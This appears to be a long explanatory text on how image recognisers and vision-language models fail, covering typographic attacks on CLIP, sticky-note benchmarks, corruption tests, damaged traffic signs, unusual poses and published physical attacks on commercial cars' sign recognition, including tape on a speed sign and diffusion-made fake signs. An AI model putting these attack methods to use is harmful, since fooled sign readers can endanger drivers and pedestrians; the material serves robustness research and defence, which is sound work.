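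An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how a written word can change the result. The first number is evidence for an apple and the second is evidence for an iPod, so the caption "apple" has the vector (1, 0) and "iPod" has (0, 1). A photograph of a plain apple has the vector (3, 0), and its cosines with the captions are 1 and 0. Adding a note with the word "iPod" on it changes the photograph's vector to (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the cosines become 0.6 and 0.8. "iPod" now has the higher score, although the evidence for an apple is as strong as before. If the fixed multiplier is 20, softmax gives "iPod" a probability of 98 per cent. If the user had included a caption that mentioned both things, with the vector (1, 1), it would have scored 0.99, higher than either label.

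### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) gave the first well-known demonstration in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They put misleading handwritten labels on common objects and had CLIP choose among the ImageNet classes. CLIP recognised a Granny Smith apple correctly, but when the apple had a piece of paper on it with the word "iPod", CLIP labelled it "iPod" with near certainty, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the plain apple. OpenAI called these typographic attacks in its post about the work, *multimodal neurons*, and noted that they need only pen and paper.

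The researchers also digitally added words to photographs, with eight copies of a word on each. CLIP's top label for a photograph of a dog was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. When "pizza" was added, "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 per cent and "pizza" rose to 83.7 per cent. When "iPod" was added to a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat".

To measure how often this works, the researchers tested several words on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal values. The word "trash" changed the label to "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" 62.2 per cent, and "meow" to "Siamese cat" 46.5 per cent. The words altered only about 8 per cent of the pixels. The researchers had looked for words that worked well, so these rates are not typical of all words.

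"Meow" is not the name of a class, so CLIP must have connected the word with cats. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* traces such connections to units that respond to both pictures and writing. One unit responds to piggy banks, dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap". Dollar signs drawn over a photograph of a poodle led CLIP to label the dog a piggy bank.

The size of the writing matters too. In *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021), the word "bike" in small letters on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence but did not change the label. The words "mountain bike" in larger letters changed the label. These are single examples, but later measurements on many photographs agree with them.

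Adding words to pictures can also improve accuracy. In an experiment summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, Stanislav Fort added the correct handwritten word to every test picture in CIFAR-10, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. An imperceptible, optimised change to a picture could still make CLIP mislabel it despite the correct word, but adding another copy of the word restored the correct label.

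### Misleading notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test, with 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Nine people took the pictures on nine different phones, indoors and outdoors. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn".

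The researchers made a second version of each photograph by painting over the writing with the note's colour. The note covers the same part of the scene in both versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the word. The stop-sign experiment did not include a control like this.

They tested 99 models that match pictures to text, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, and 12 chat models that answer questions about pictures. A chat model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, and a language model, which uses the vectors to write an answer. Every model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. For the open chat models, the number before the B in the name is the model's size in billions of adjustable weights.

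| Model | Kind | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | Matches pictures to text | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16, LAION-2B training data | Matches pictures to text | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | Matches pictures to text | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | Chat | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | Chat | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | Chat | 99.0 | 84.9 |
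| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | Chat | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chat | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The 99 matching models lost an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's CLIP did worse than guessing, choosing the written word in about two-thirds of the photographs. When the researchers replaced the handwriting with a computer font, the average loss rose to 36 points, perhaps because print is easier to read. Larger notes also caused more errors.

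Training data had a large effect. Ten models with the same ViT-B-16 design scored between 68 and 92 per cent on the misleading notes, depending on which collection of captioned pictures they were trained on. A model trained on the unfiltered CommonPool collection scored 88.7 per cent, while one trained only on the CommonPool pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches scored 71.2. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passed on the older model's weakness. A likely reason is that CLIP gives high ratings to pictures in which the writing repeats the caption, so the filtered collection contains a larger share of them. Some of the more resistant models may just be worse at recognising written words.

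The vision encoder's design also matters. SigLIP models resisted the notes better than CLIP models trained on the same data (75.8 against 69.0 per cent on average). Models with smaller patches generally did worse, perhaps because small patches preserve more of the handwriting. ViT-B trained on the same data scored 74.7 per cent with patches 32 pixels wide and 69.2 per cent with patches 16 pixels wide. The number of adjustable weights in a matching model made no noticeable difference.

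In the chat models, the language model can make up for a weak encoder. All the LLaVA models in the test use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which scored only 33.9 per cent by itself. LLaVA scored about 58 per cent with the two smaller language models and 84.9 per cent with the largest, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify most of the objects. Factors other than size also matter, since the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the notes better by itself, but LLaVA showed no clear gain in resistance and its overall performance fell.

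GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have newer successors, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The notes were also a fairly mild test, because the words were unrelated to the objects or the scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a stronger method, SceneTAP, in which a language model plans what to write and where to put it so that the text looks natural. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even in physical scenes. Printed text can also influence machines that take instructions, because a model may treat words in a picture as a command.

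### Choosing between the word and the object

A written word is local because it fits in a small part of the picture, but a model that can read it must be sensitive to the order of its letters. The misleading notes therefore expose a different weakness than shuffled tiles and scrambled silhouettes do. A model can use the arrangement of an object's parts and still give a nearby word too much weight. SigLIP ViT-B/16 was among the best models on the visual anagrams, yet a SigLIP model of the same design scored almost 18 points lower when sticky notes were added.

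In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) put misleading words on ImageNet pictures and trained simple classifiers to identify either the word or the object from CLIP models' summary vector for the picture at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the final layer, a simple classifier could identify the word more than 99 per cent of the time in every model tested. The models had evidently recognised the word correctly, and the error came from using it to identify the object.

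How serious the error is depends partly on how the test is set up. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, cautioned against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. CLIP may represent the picture as an apple with a note on it, but the test makes it pick one ImageNet class. He later reported that better-worded captions greatly reduced such errors, which supports his view. In the invented example, the caption that mentioned both the apple and the word scored highest.

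This objection is weaker for the chat models in the sticky-note test. The researchers asked them "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the object and the written word as the two answers. For a clock with a note saying "taxi", the correct answer is the clock, but the smaller LLaVA models still got about two in five of these questions wrong.

People can't entirely ignore writing either. In the Stroop effect, they are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the colour a word is printed in and the word spells out a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP this task and found a very high error rate. They note that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot take longer over a difficult item. A person looking at the labelled apple also reads "iPod", but knows that the paper is a separate object and that writing on it does not change the fruit.

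### Remedies and the cost to reading

Not every model trained on captions has this problem to the same degree. *CLIPPO* (2022) tested a single network that processes both pictures and text as pixels, along with more conventional models, and all of them largely ignored misleading notes in an earlier set of photographs.

One remedy is to train the model on pictures that contain less writing. *Less is More* (2023) reports that removing pictures with text from the training data, or blurring the text, made CLIP more robust. The drawback is that a model trained this way has less chance to learn to read, and some objects, such as cartons and road signs, are easiest to identify by their words.

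Another defence is to change the captions used for classification. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) adds a trained vector to the text for each label. This raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading words from 46.82 to 64.52 per cent, and lowered average accuracy on ordinary pictures only from 61.55 to 60.91 per cent. The method changes only the text, so the picture's vector still encodes the written word, and a user who wants CLIP to read it can leave out the added vector.

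Hufe and colleagues instead switched off part of the vision encoder. They measured how much of each attention head's attention fell on the area with writing, then disabled the heads one by one, starting with those that attended to it most. They kept a head disabled only if this reduced the errors caused by misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. They disabled at most about a tenth of the heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on ImageNet pictures with misleading words, and the method also helped on real photographs.

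The loss on ordinary pictures is small because most of them can be classified without reading, so it understates the harm to tasks that require reading. Hufe and colleagues call the altered models "dyslexic" and recommend them for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading, such as diagnosing skin lesions. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that choosing heads by their attention becomes less reliable in deeper models, and offers a way to find the components that process words that doesn't need labelled examples.

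Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models avoided this trade-off, making chat models both less susceptible to misleading notes and better at reading text in pictures. *QuISE* (2026) tries to keep useful writing by editing only the text that is irrelevant to the user's question. Relevance is easier to judge for some questions than others. If someone asks what is in a carton, the word "milk" printed on it is probably the best evidence available, but the same word on a sticky note may be a prank.

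## Damage, dirt, wear and unusual angles

Most changes to an object's appearance are not meant to fool a recogniser, but they affect its score through the same calculations as a sticker does. Signs fade, rust, bend and collect mud, people shoot at them or scrawl on them, and a vehicle can end up on its side.

### What damage does to the picture

Fading and fog reduce contrast. Suppose a filter subtracts the brightness of a stop sign's red paint from that of the white letter beside it, then subtracts a constant of 60, and the activation function replaces negative results with zero. With white at 230 and red at 80, the output is 90. If the sun bleaches the red to 180, the difference is 50 and the output is zero. A person can still see the edge of the letter, but this unit no longer responds to it. Rescaling the pixel values before the first layer can make up for an even loss of contrast, but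 not for glare that pushes both the letter and the paint to the maximum value of 255, because no difference is left to enlarge. Fading also shifts colours, which mainly affects units that respond to a particular colour.

Rust, mud, snow and graffiti hide parts of the surface and add false edges, just as an object in front does. A bullet hole adds a small dark circle, often with chipped paint around it. A streak of rust down the left side of a 3 could add the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, so a system might read a speed limit of 30 as 80.

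Bending an octagonal sign moves its edges, so they no longer meet at 135 degrees, and a fold can put half the sign in shadow. Unusual positions change even more of the picture. Turning an object upside down reverses the arrangement of its parts, and turning it towards the camera makes some parts look shorter and hides others. Surface patterns such as fur often change less than outlines do.

### Measuring robustness with graded corruptions

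Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a widely used test called ImageNet-C. They used software to alter ImageNet photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of pictures that recogniser $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

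$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Suppose AlexNet got 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the pictures wrong at the five levels, and a newer network got 20, 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent wrong. The newer network's corruption error would be 280 ÷ 400, or 70 per cent. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better.

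The table combines the original results for AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with newer results from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a successor to the self-supervised DINOv2. SigLIP 2 and PE-core were trained on pictures paired with text.

| Recogniser | Errors on ordinary pictures (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9 | 30.0 |
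| DINOv2 | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| PE-core | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 |

ResNet-50 scored better than AlexNet mainly because it was more accurate to begin with. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on ordinary pictures before dividing ResNet-50's result by AlexNet's, ResNet-50 scored 105 per cent, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. DINOv3 has made more progress in handling corruption itself. It makes about 27 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on ordinary pictures, and its mCE of about 20 per cent means its advantage is even larger on corrupted ones. Training ResNet-50 on repainted pictures as well as ordinary ones, the method meant to reduce texture bias, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 per cent.

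Newer models may have improved partly because they had already seen similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the huge collections of web pictures behind many of these models already contain blur, noise and compression. They therefore devised six highly artificial distortions, one of which pastes pieces of other images over the object, and tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 categories. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person, and beat them by a wide margin on pictures covered with pasted pieces or geometric shapes. But models and people often failed on different pictures, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models also used the background. Matching human accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model recognises objects as people do.

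These scores also depend on the choice of severity and reference model. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes the highest severity of ImageNet-C because it often obscures the object. In *Later Is Better* (2026), small vision transformers averaged between 41 and 51 per cent correct at the highest severity of two newer, harder sets of corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to vision-language models, but it uses 49 corruptions and a different reference model, so its scores cannot be compared with those in the table.

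ImageNet-C is also limited because it alters the whole picture rather than just the object. Its contrast change is a little like fading and its elastic stretching is a little like bending, but none of its alterations resemble rust, graffiti or a bullet hole.

### Traffic signs in bad conditions

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on traffic signs. They used visual-effects software to add 12 conditions, each at five levels, to video from Belgian streets, then cropped signs of 14 types from the footage. They trained a small CNN and several simpler classifiers on 7,292 signs without these effects.

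Video-encoding errors, which can shift pieces of the picture out of place, did the most harm. Even the mildest level lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 30 per cent. Severe blur or overexposure lowered it by at least 27 per cent. Darkening lowered it by at most a few per cent, because the researchers had rescaled the pixel values beforehand. Rain did much of its harm at the mildest level, when drops already covered a good deal of the scene. Temel and colleagues conclude that conditions do the most harm when they remove or misplace the sign's structure. This doesn't show that the classifiers used the whole sign, since blur destroys the strokes of a letter as well as the sign's outline.

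Adding examples of bad conditions to the training set did not always help. Average accuracy fell slightly when the researchers added altered versions of only 20 signs of each type, all already in the training set. Simulated signs with more varied angles and lighting raised the CNN's accuracy by 2.2 per cent on average.

Real darkness may be harder to handle than darkness added by software. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary classifiers recognised only about half of a set of German signs when the brightness changed between night-time and daytime photographs. A more recent system, described in *SignRAG* (2025), retrieves similar signs from a database and uses a language model to choose the answer. It averaged 82 per cent accuracy on photographs from a vehicle's camera, about 13 percentage points less than on ideal images.

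A good ImageNet-C score doesn't reliably predict sign recognition either. DINOv3 had the lowest mCE in the table, but it scored 87.5 per cent on ordinary photographs of German signs, compared with 94.8 per cent for PE-core. DINOv3 was trained without captions, which makes it harder for a model to learn letters and numbers.

### Photographs of damaged signs

Few studies have tested recognisers on signs with real damage. In one of them, *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary classifier labelled 90.1 per cent of these signs correctly. Training with common corruptions such as noise and blur raised this to 93.4 per cent, and training with realistic computer-generated damage raised it to 95.4. Typical wear was therefore a fairly modest problem for this classifier, though an average can hide much worse results for particular kinds of damage.

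Irshad and colleagues say that large, labelled collections of real damage are scarce. Two other recent collections are small and are used to test whether a model can assess a sign's condition, not whether it can read the sign. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) uses 970 pairs of photographs from National Highways, the English road authority, but only 20 examples have vandalised faces. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) uses 706 pictures of damaged signs, of which 89 were newly collected, 317 came from a public dataset and 300 were simulated. So there is little evidence on how much bullet holes, for example, affect recognition compared with rust or fading.

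### Plain stickers in a carefully chosen place

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a place where a plain black or white rectangle would make a classifier misread several different signs. They took Street View pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and found the area shared by all three signs. They edited rectangles into the pictures throughout that area, with widths and heights from 5 to 50 per cent of the sign's. For each size, they kept the position that gave wrong labels the highest average confidence. The classifier was a small CNN like the one in the stop-sign experiment.

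The most effective black rectangle measured 40 by 50 per cent of the sign, and with it in place the system gave wrong labels with an average confidence of over 80 per cent. The most effective white one measured 25 by 35 per cent, and the average confidence was just over 42 per cent. The researchers also tried pairs of stickers. Across all the best arrangements, signs kept their correct labels only twice. The most common wrong answer was the pedestrian crossing sign.

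Larger black stickers worked better, as one would expect if they simply hid more of the sign. White stickers worked best at a medium size, so the area they covered can't fully explain their effect.

This experiment falls between accidental damage and a deliberate attack. The stickers have no computed pattern, and a repair or a peeling label could leave a similar mark. But their size and position came from a search that used the classifier's outputs, so a sticker in a random place would probably do less harm. Estimating the risk from ordinary stickers would require knowing what share of all positions causes an error, not just which position is most harmful. The search and the test also used the same three pictures and one small classifier, so the results are weak evidence that the stickers would work on any sign.

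### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

An undamaged object can also be hard to recognise from an unusual angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 things that a car might meet, such as a school bus and a fire engine. The CNN Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83 per cent of the pictures of the objects from common viewpoints. When the researchers chose the rotation, position and distance at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent. A turn of only 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, ResNet-50 also got 99.4 per cent wrong, and the detector YOLOv3 got 75.5 per cent wrong.

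The 3.09 per cent figure overstates the effect of rotation, because many of the random distances made the object look small, and most of the correct answers came when it was close to the camera.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation by showing the same 51 objects upright and turned, without a background. People and models chose between two names, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

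| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The test was somewhat biased against networks, because another network, EfficientNet, had already got nearly half of the unusual poses wrong. On the other poses, the five vision networks averaged 80.0 per cent, still well below people with unlimited time. Networks mislabelled a turned stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs looked like matches, while most people recognised it even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people relied more on overall structure and networks more on details. Gemini's score shows that at least one model can now recognise objects in unusual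 poses, although the cause of its advantage is unknown.

A model can name a turned object without knowing how far it has turned. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open vision-language models detected whether an object had turned 84.2 per cent of the time. They averaged only 37.1 per cent on questions that compared the turn with 90 degrees. People scored 93.3 per cent on these questions, and guessing would score 33.3. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that models matched rotated photographs well but did much worse with sketches. GPT-5.2 recognised only 53 per cent of rotated printed characters as the same character.

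### Random damage and chosen damage

The tests on ImageNet-C and on really damaged signs measure average performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich write this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

the probability of a correct label $y$, averaged over corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$. An attacker is interested in the worst case,

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

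which is the lowest accuracy that any change $\delta$ smaller than a limit $b$ can produce. One rare, harmful change barely affects the average, but it can determine the worst case.

Irshad and colleagues measured both kinds of performance on signs. For the worst case, they trained an image generator on pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched for realistic damage that would cause a classifier to make errors. The search ran for up to 15 rounds of 30 candidates and kept whichever candidate most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label. On two sets of signs, ResNet-18 scored 96.5 and 99.6 per cent without damage, but only 4.6 and 1.3 per cent with the chosen damage. People rated the realism of the damaged signs at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for real signs.

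The contrast with 90.1 per cent on real damage does not isolate the effect of searching, because the pictures differed and the researchers had set the maximum strength of the damage high enough for about 98 per cent of attacks to succeed. Still, searching can make a large difference. If only 1 per cent of possible damage patterns fool a classifier on a given sign, it will be right 99 per cent of the time under random damage. But an attacker who tries 450 independent patterns has a $1 - 0.99^{450}$, or 98.9 per cent, chance of finding one that works. A search that builds on its best result so far can do better.

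The difference is even greater when an attacker can adjust every pixel, because random changes mostly cancel out. A random change typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the most efficient change to flip the label of a linear classifier that takes $d$ pixel values as input. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, that is about 388 times as large. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, note that earlier work extended this rule to more general classifiers.

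A method can improve average performance and leave the worst case almost as bad. Other researchers had already defeated adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it still made a network change its answer 41 per cent less often under small, ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and slight tilts.

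## What happens when the recogniser is part of a working product

In most of the experiments so far, the recogniser gave one label to one picture. A car that reads road signs takes many pictures of each sign as it approaches, combines the results, and then shows the driver a symbol or changes its speed. The steps after recognition can correct a recogniser's mistake or preserve it.

### From the camera to the brakes

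A camera behind the windscreen films the road, commonly at about 20 frames a second. In each frame, a detector finds the signs, and either it or a separate classifier identifies them. If the detector misses a sign, it can still find it in the next frame, where the sign looks larger. A sign that is 50 pixels wide at 30 metres is 150 pixels wide at 10 metres. Errors caused by distance or a passing shadow therefore tend to disappear as the car gets closer, but an error caused by a sticker across a number may remain, because the sticker also gets larger and clearer.

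A tracker then links detections in successive frames that probably belong to the same sign, and the system can combine their labels, for example by a vote. If a 30 sign is read correctly in nine frames and as 80 in one, the vote removes the error. But if a sticker causes the system to read 80 in most frames, the vote will give 80.

Some cars also compare the camera's reading with a speed limit stored in a map. A stored limit of 30 could overrule a false reading of 80, but it could also overrule a correct reading of a temporary sign at roadworks, so the designers have to decide which source to trust. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered camera-based sign recognition. The websites and manuals for 12 of those 13 mentioned only the camera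 as a source.

The effect of an error depends on how the car uses the label. In many cars, the only result is a symbol on the dashboard, which the driver can ignore. In others, cruise control can adopt the wrong speed limit. A driverless car has no driver to notice the mistake, though its software can also consider other traffic and its map.

### Thirty chances to see one sign

Suppose a car examines a sign in 30 frames, which is a second and a half of video, and accepts that the sign is there if it detects it in even one of them. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign then has to succeed in every frame. If the attack works in 90 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is

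$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success. If the car accepts the fake in just 10 per cent of frames, the probability that it does so at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

The hiding attack looks far stronger in a test of single frames, yet it nearly always fails, and the weak fake nearly always succeeds.

A stricter rule reverses this. If the car accepts a sign only after detecting it in three frames in a row, it accepts the fake about 2.5 per cent of the time. But if it detects a real sign in only 10 per cent of frames, it also accepts that sign just 2.5 per cent of the time, so the hiding attack succeeds in 97.5 per cent of cases. Changing the number of frames can't protect a car against both attacks.

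Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost the same. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the other. If the 30 frames amounted to three independent views, the hiding attack would succeed 73 per cent of the time and the fake 27 per cent. If all 30 were identical, the figures would be 90 and 10 per cent. The gap between the two attacks depends on how much the view changes during the approach.

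### Published attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest test of commercial systems so far. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, out of a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they used and call them C1 to C4.

Wang and colleagues tried three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector: RP2, SIB and FTE. RP2 comes from the team that ran the original stop-sign experiment. All three methods had already worked on recognisers other than those used to compute the pattern. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on two public detectors instead, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

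The researchers attached the printed patterns to stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour signs on the roof of a car park, then drove past at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons. Three attacks, two substitute detectors and five combinations of car and sign made 30 set-ups, and they tested each one three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The table also shows the result of a separate memory test.

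| Car | Signs it reads | Attack set-ups that worked | Remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 2 of 12 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Both successful attacks made C2 miss the stop sign in all three runs. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the substitute model, and the other used SIB with YOLO v5. In the original research, RP2 had transferred to other recognisers only 18.9 per cent of the time and SIB 46.1 per cent, so C2's stop-sign recogniser was more vulnerable than the academic models. None of the attacks worked on the same car's speed-limit recogniser.

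Across all 30 set-ups, the success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original research. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, and its designers had fooled one unnamed commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars here. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods without the original code. In matching tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals and their version of SIB did better, so poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the low success rate.

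Three runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one set-up. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as about 37 per cent, and three failures with a rate as high as about 63 per cent. The low overall rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by the five brands on their list. They tested one model from each of four brands, and other models may use different cameras or software.

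### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars stored signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past its location. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as though the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most, so these cars evidently stored the sign's type and position and cleared them only after passing the spot.

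Such a memory suits the way drivers use signs. The cars that read speed limits showed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign, because the limit begins to apply there. C2 displayed a stop sign until the car had passed it. One second of clear view was enough to store a sign, so an attack that hides the sign for most of the approach can still fail.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. C1 resisted all six attacks tried on it, even though it showed no lasting memory. The only car that the attacks fooled was C2, which did have a memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor. The carmakers' detectors may also differ too much from the public ones for most patterns to transfer.

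The slow driving also favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but less than four at 30. If a car needs one second to store a sign, and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, the attack would hide it for the whole distance about 10 per cent of the time at the lower speed and 66 per cent at the higher. This assumes that the seconds are independent and that the attack works equally well at both speeds.

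Wang and colleagues wrote a general formula for this effect. They divide the approach into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, $h_i$ for a hiding attack and $g_i$ for a fake sign. If the car can normally detect the sign from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The probabilities that the attacks succeed over the whole approach are

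$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{d/(nvt)}.$$

With five chances and a 50 per cent success rate at each, $H$ is 3.1 per cent and $A$ is 96.9 per cent. The researchers photographed printed attacks outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, then used the formula to estimate how well the three hiding attacks would work against a car with a memory. The table shows percentages, first for the detector each attack was designed to fool and then averaged over six other detectors.

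| Attack | Frames hidden, own detector | Whole approach, own detector | Frames hidden, other detectors | Whole approach, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs would probably store it at that range. The formula shows this weakness, which the average over all frames hides. Oddly, RP2 and FTE do better over the whole approach against other detectors than against the ones they were designed to fool. This is probably because the figures for other detectors are averages, which one or two easily fooled detectors could raise.

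Under the formula, a hiding attack fails if the car displays the sign at any time before passing it, even if that is too late to be useful. An attack that counts as a failure could therefore still be dangerous. According to the British Highway Code, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs 23 metres to stop. At that speed, a driver who relied on a warning that first appeared 10 metres from a stop sign would go past it.

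### Tape on a speed limit sign

The best-known error by a car on sale was caused by a strip of tape rather than a computed pattern. In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that its researchers had stuck a strip of black tape about five centimetres long on a 35-mile-an-hour sign, extending the middle stroke of the 3. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85. When the driver switched on cruise control, which could take its speed from the sign, the car began to speed up, and the driver braked.

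Taking more frames would not have helped, because the camera read the same altered number each time. A map probably would have, since 85 mph is the highest speed limit in the United States and applies only to one toll road in Texas. Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the sign. A person might well misread the number, but would be unlikely to believe an 85 mph limit on an ordinary road.

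McAfee tried a newer Mobileye camera, which did not make the mistake, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras in its new cars. The case still shows how a small local change can pass through every stage of a product and affect the car's speed.

### Fake signs that look like graffiti

Making a car detect a sign that isn't there should be easier than hiding a real one, and the results in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fit that expectation. Their method, DiffSign, uses a diffusion model to produce pictures that a detector labels as a road sign but most people see as something else, such as graffiti of a ghost.

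The method repeatedly adjusts the random noise from which the diffusion model starts, in order to lower the loss

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d.$$

The term $L_d$ measures how far the detector's confidence in the chosen sign falls below the threshold for reporting it. The term $L_s$ measures how poorly the picture matches a description such as "with a ghost on it", according to CLIP. The description doesn't mention the sign, which discourages the diffusion model from writing the word STOP. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

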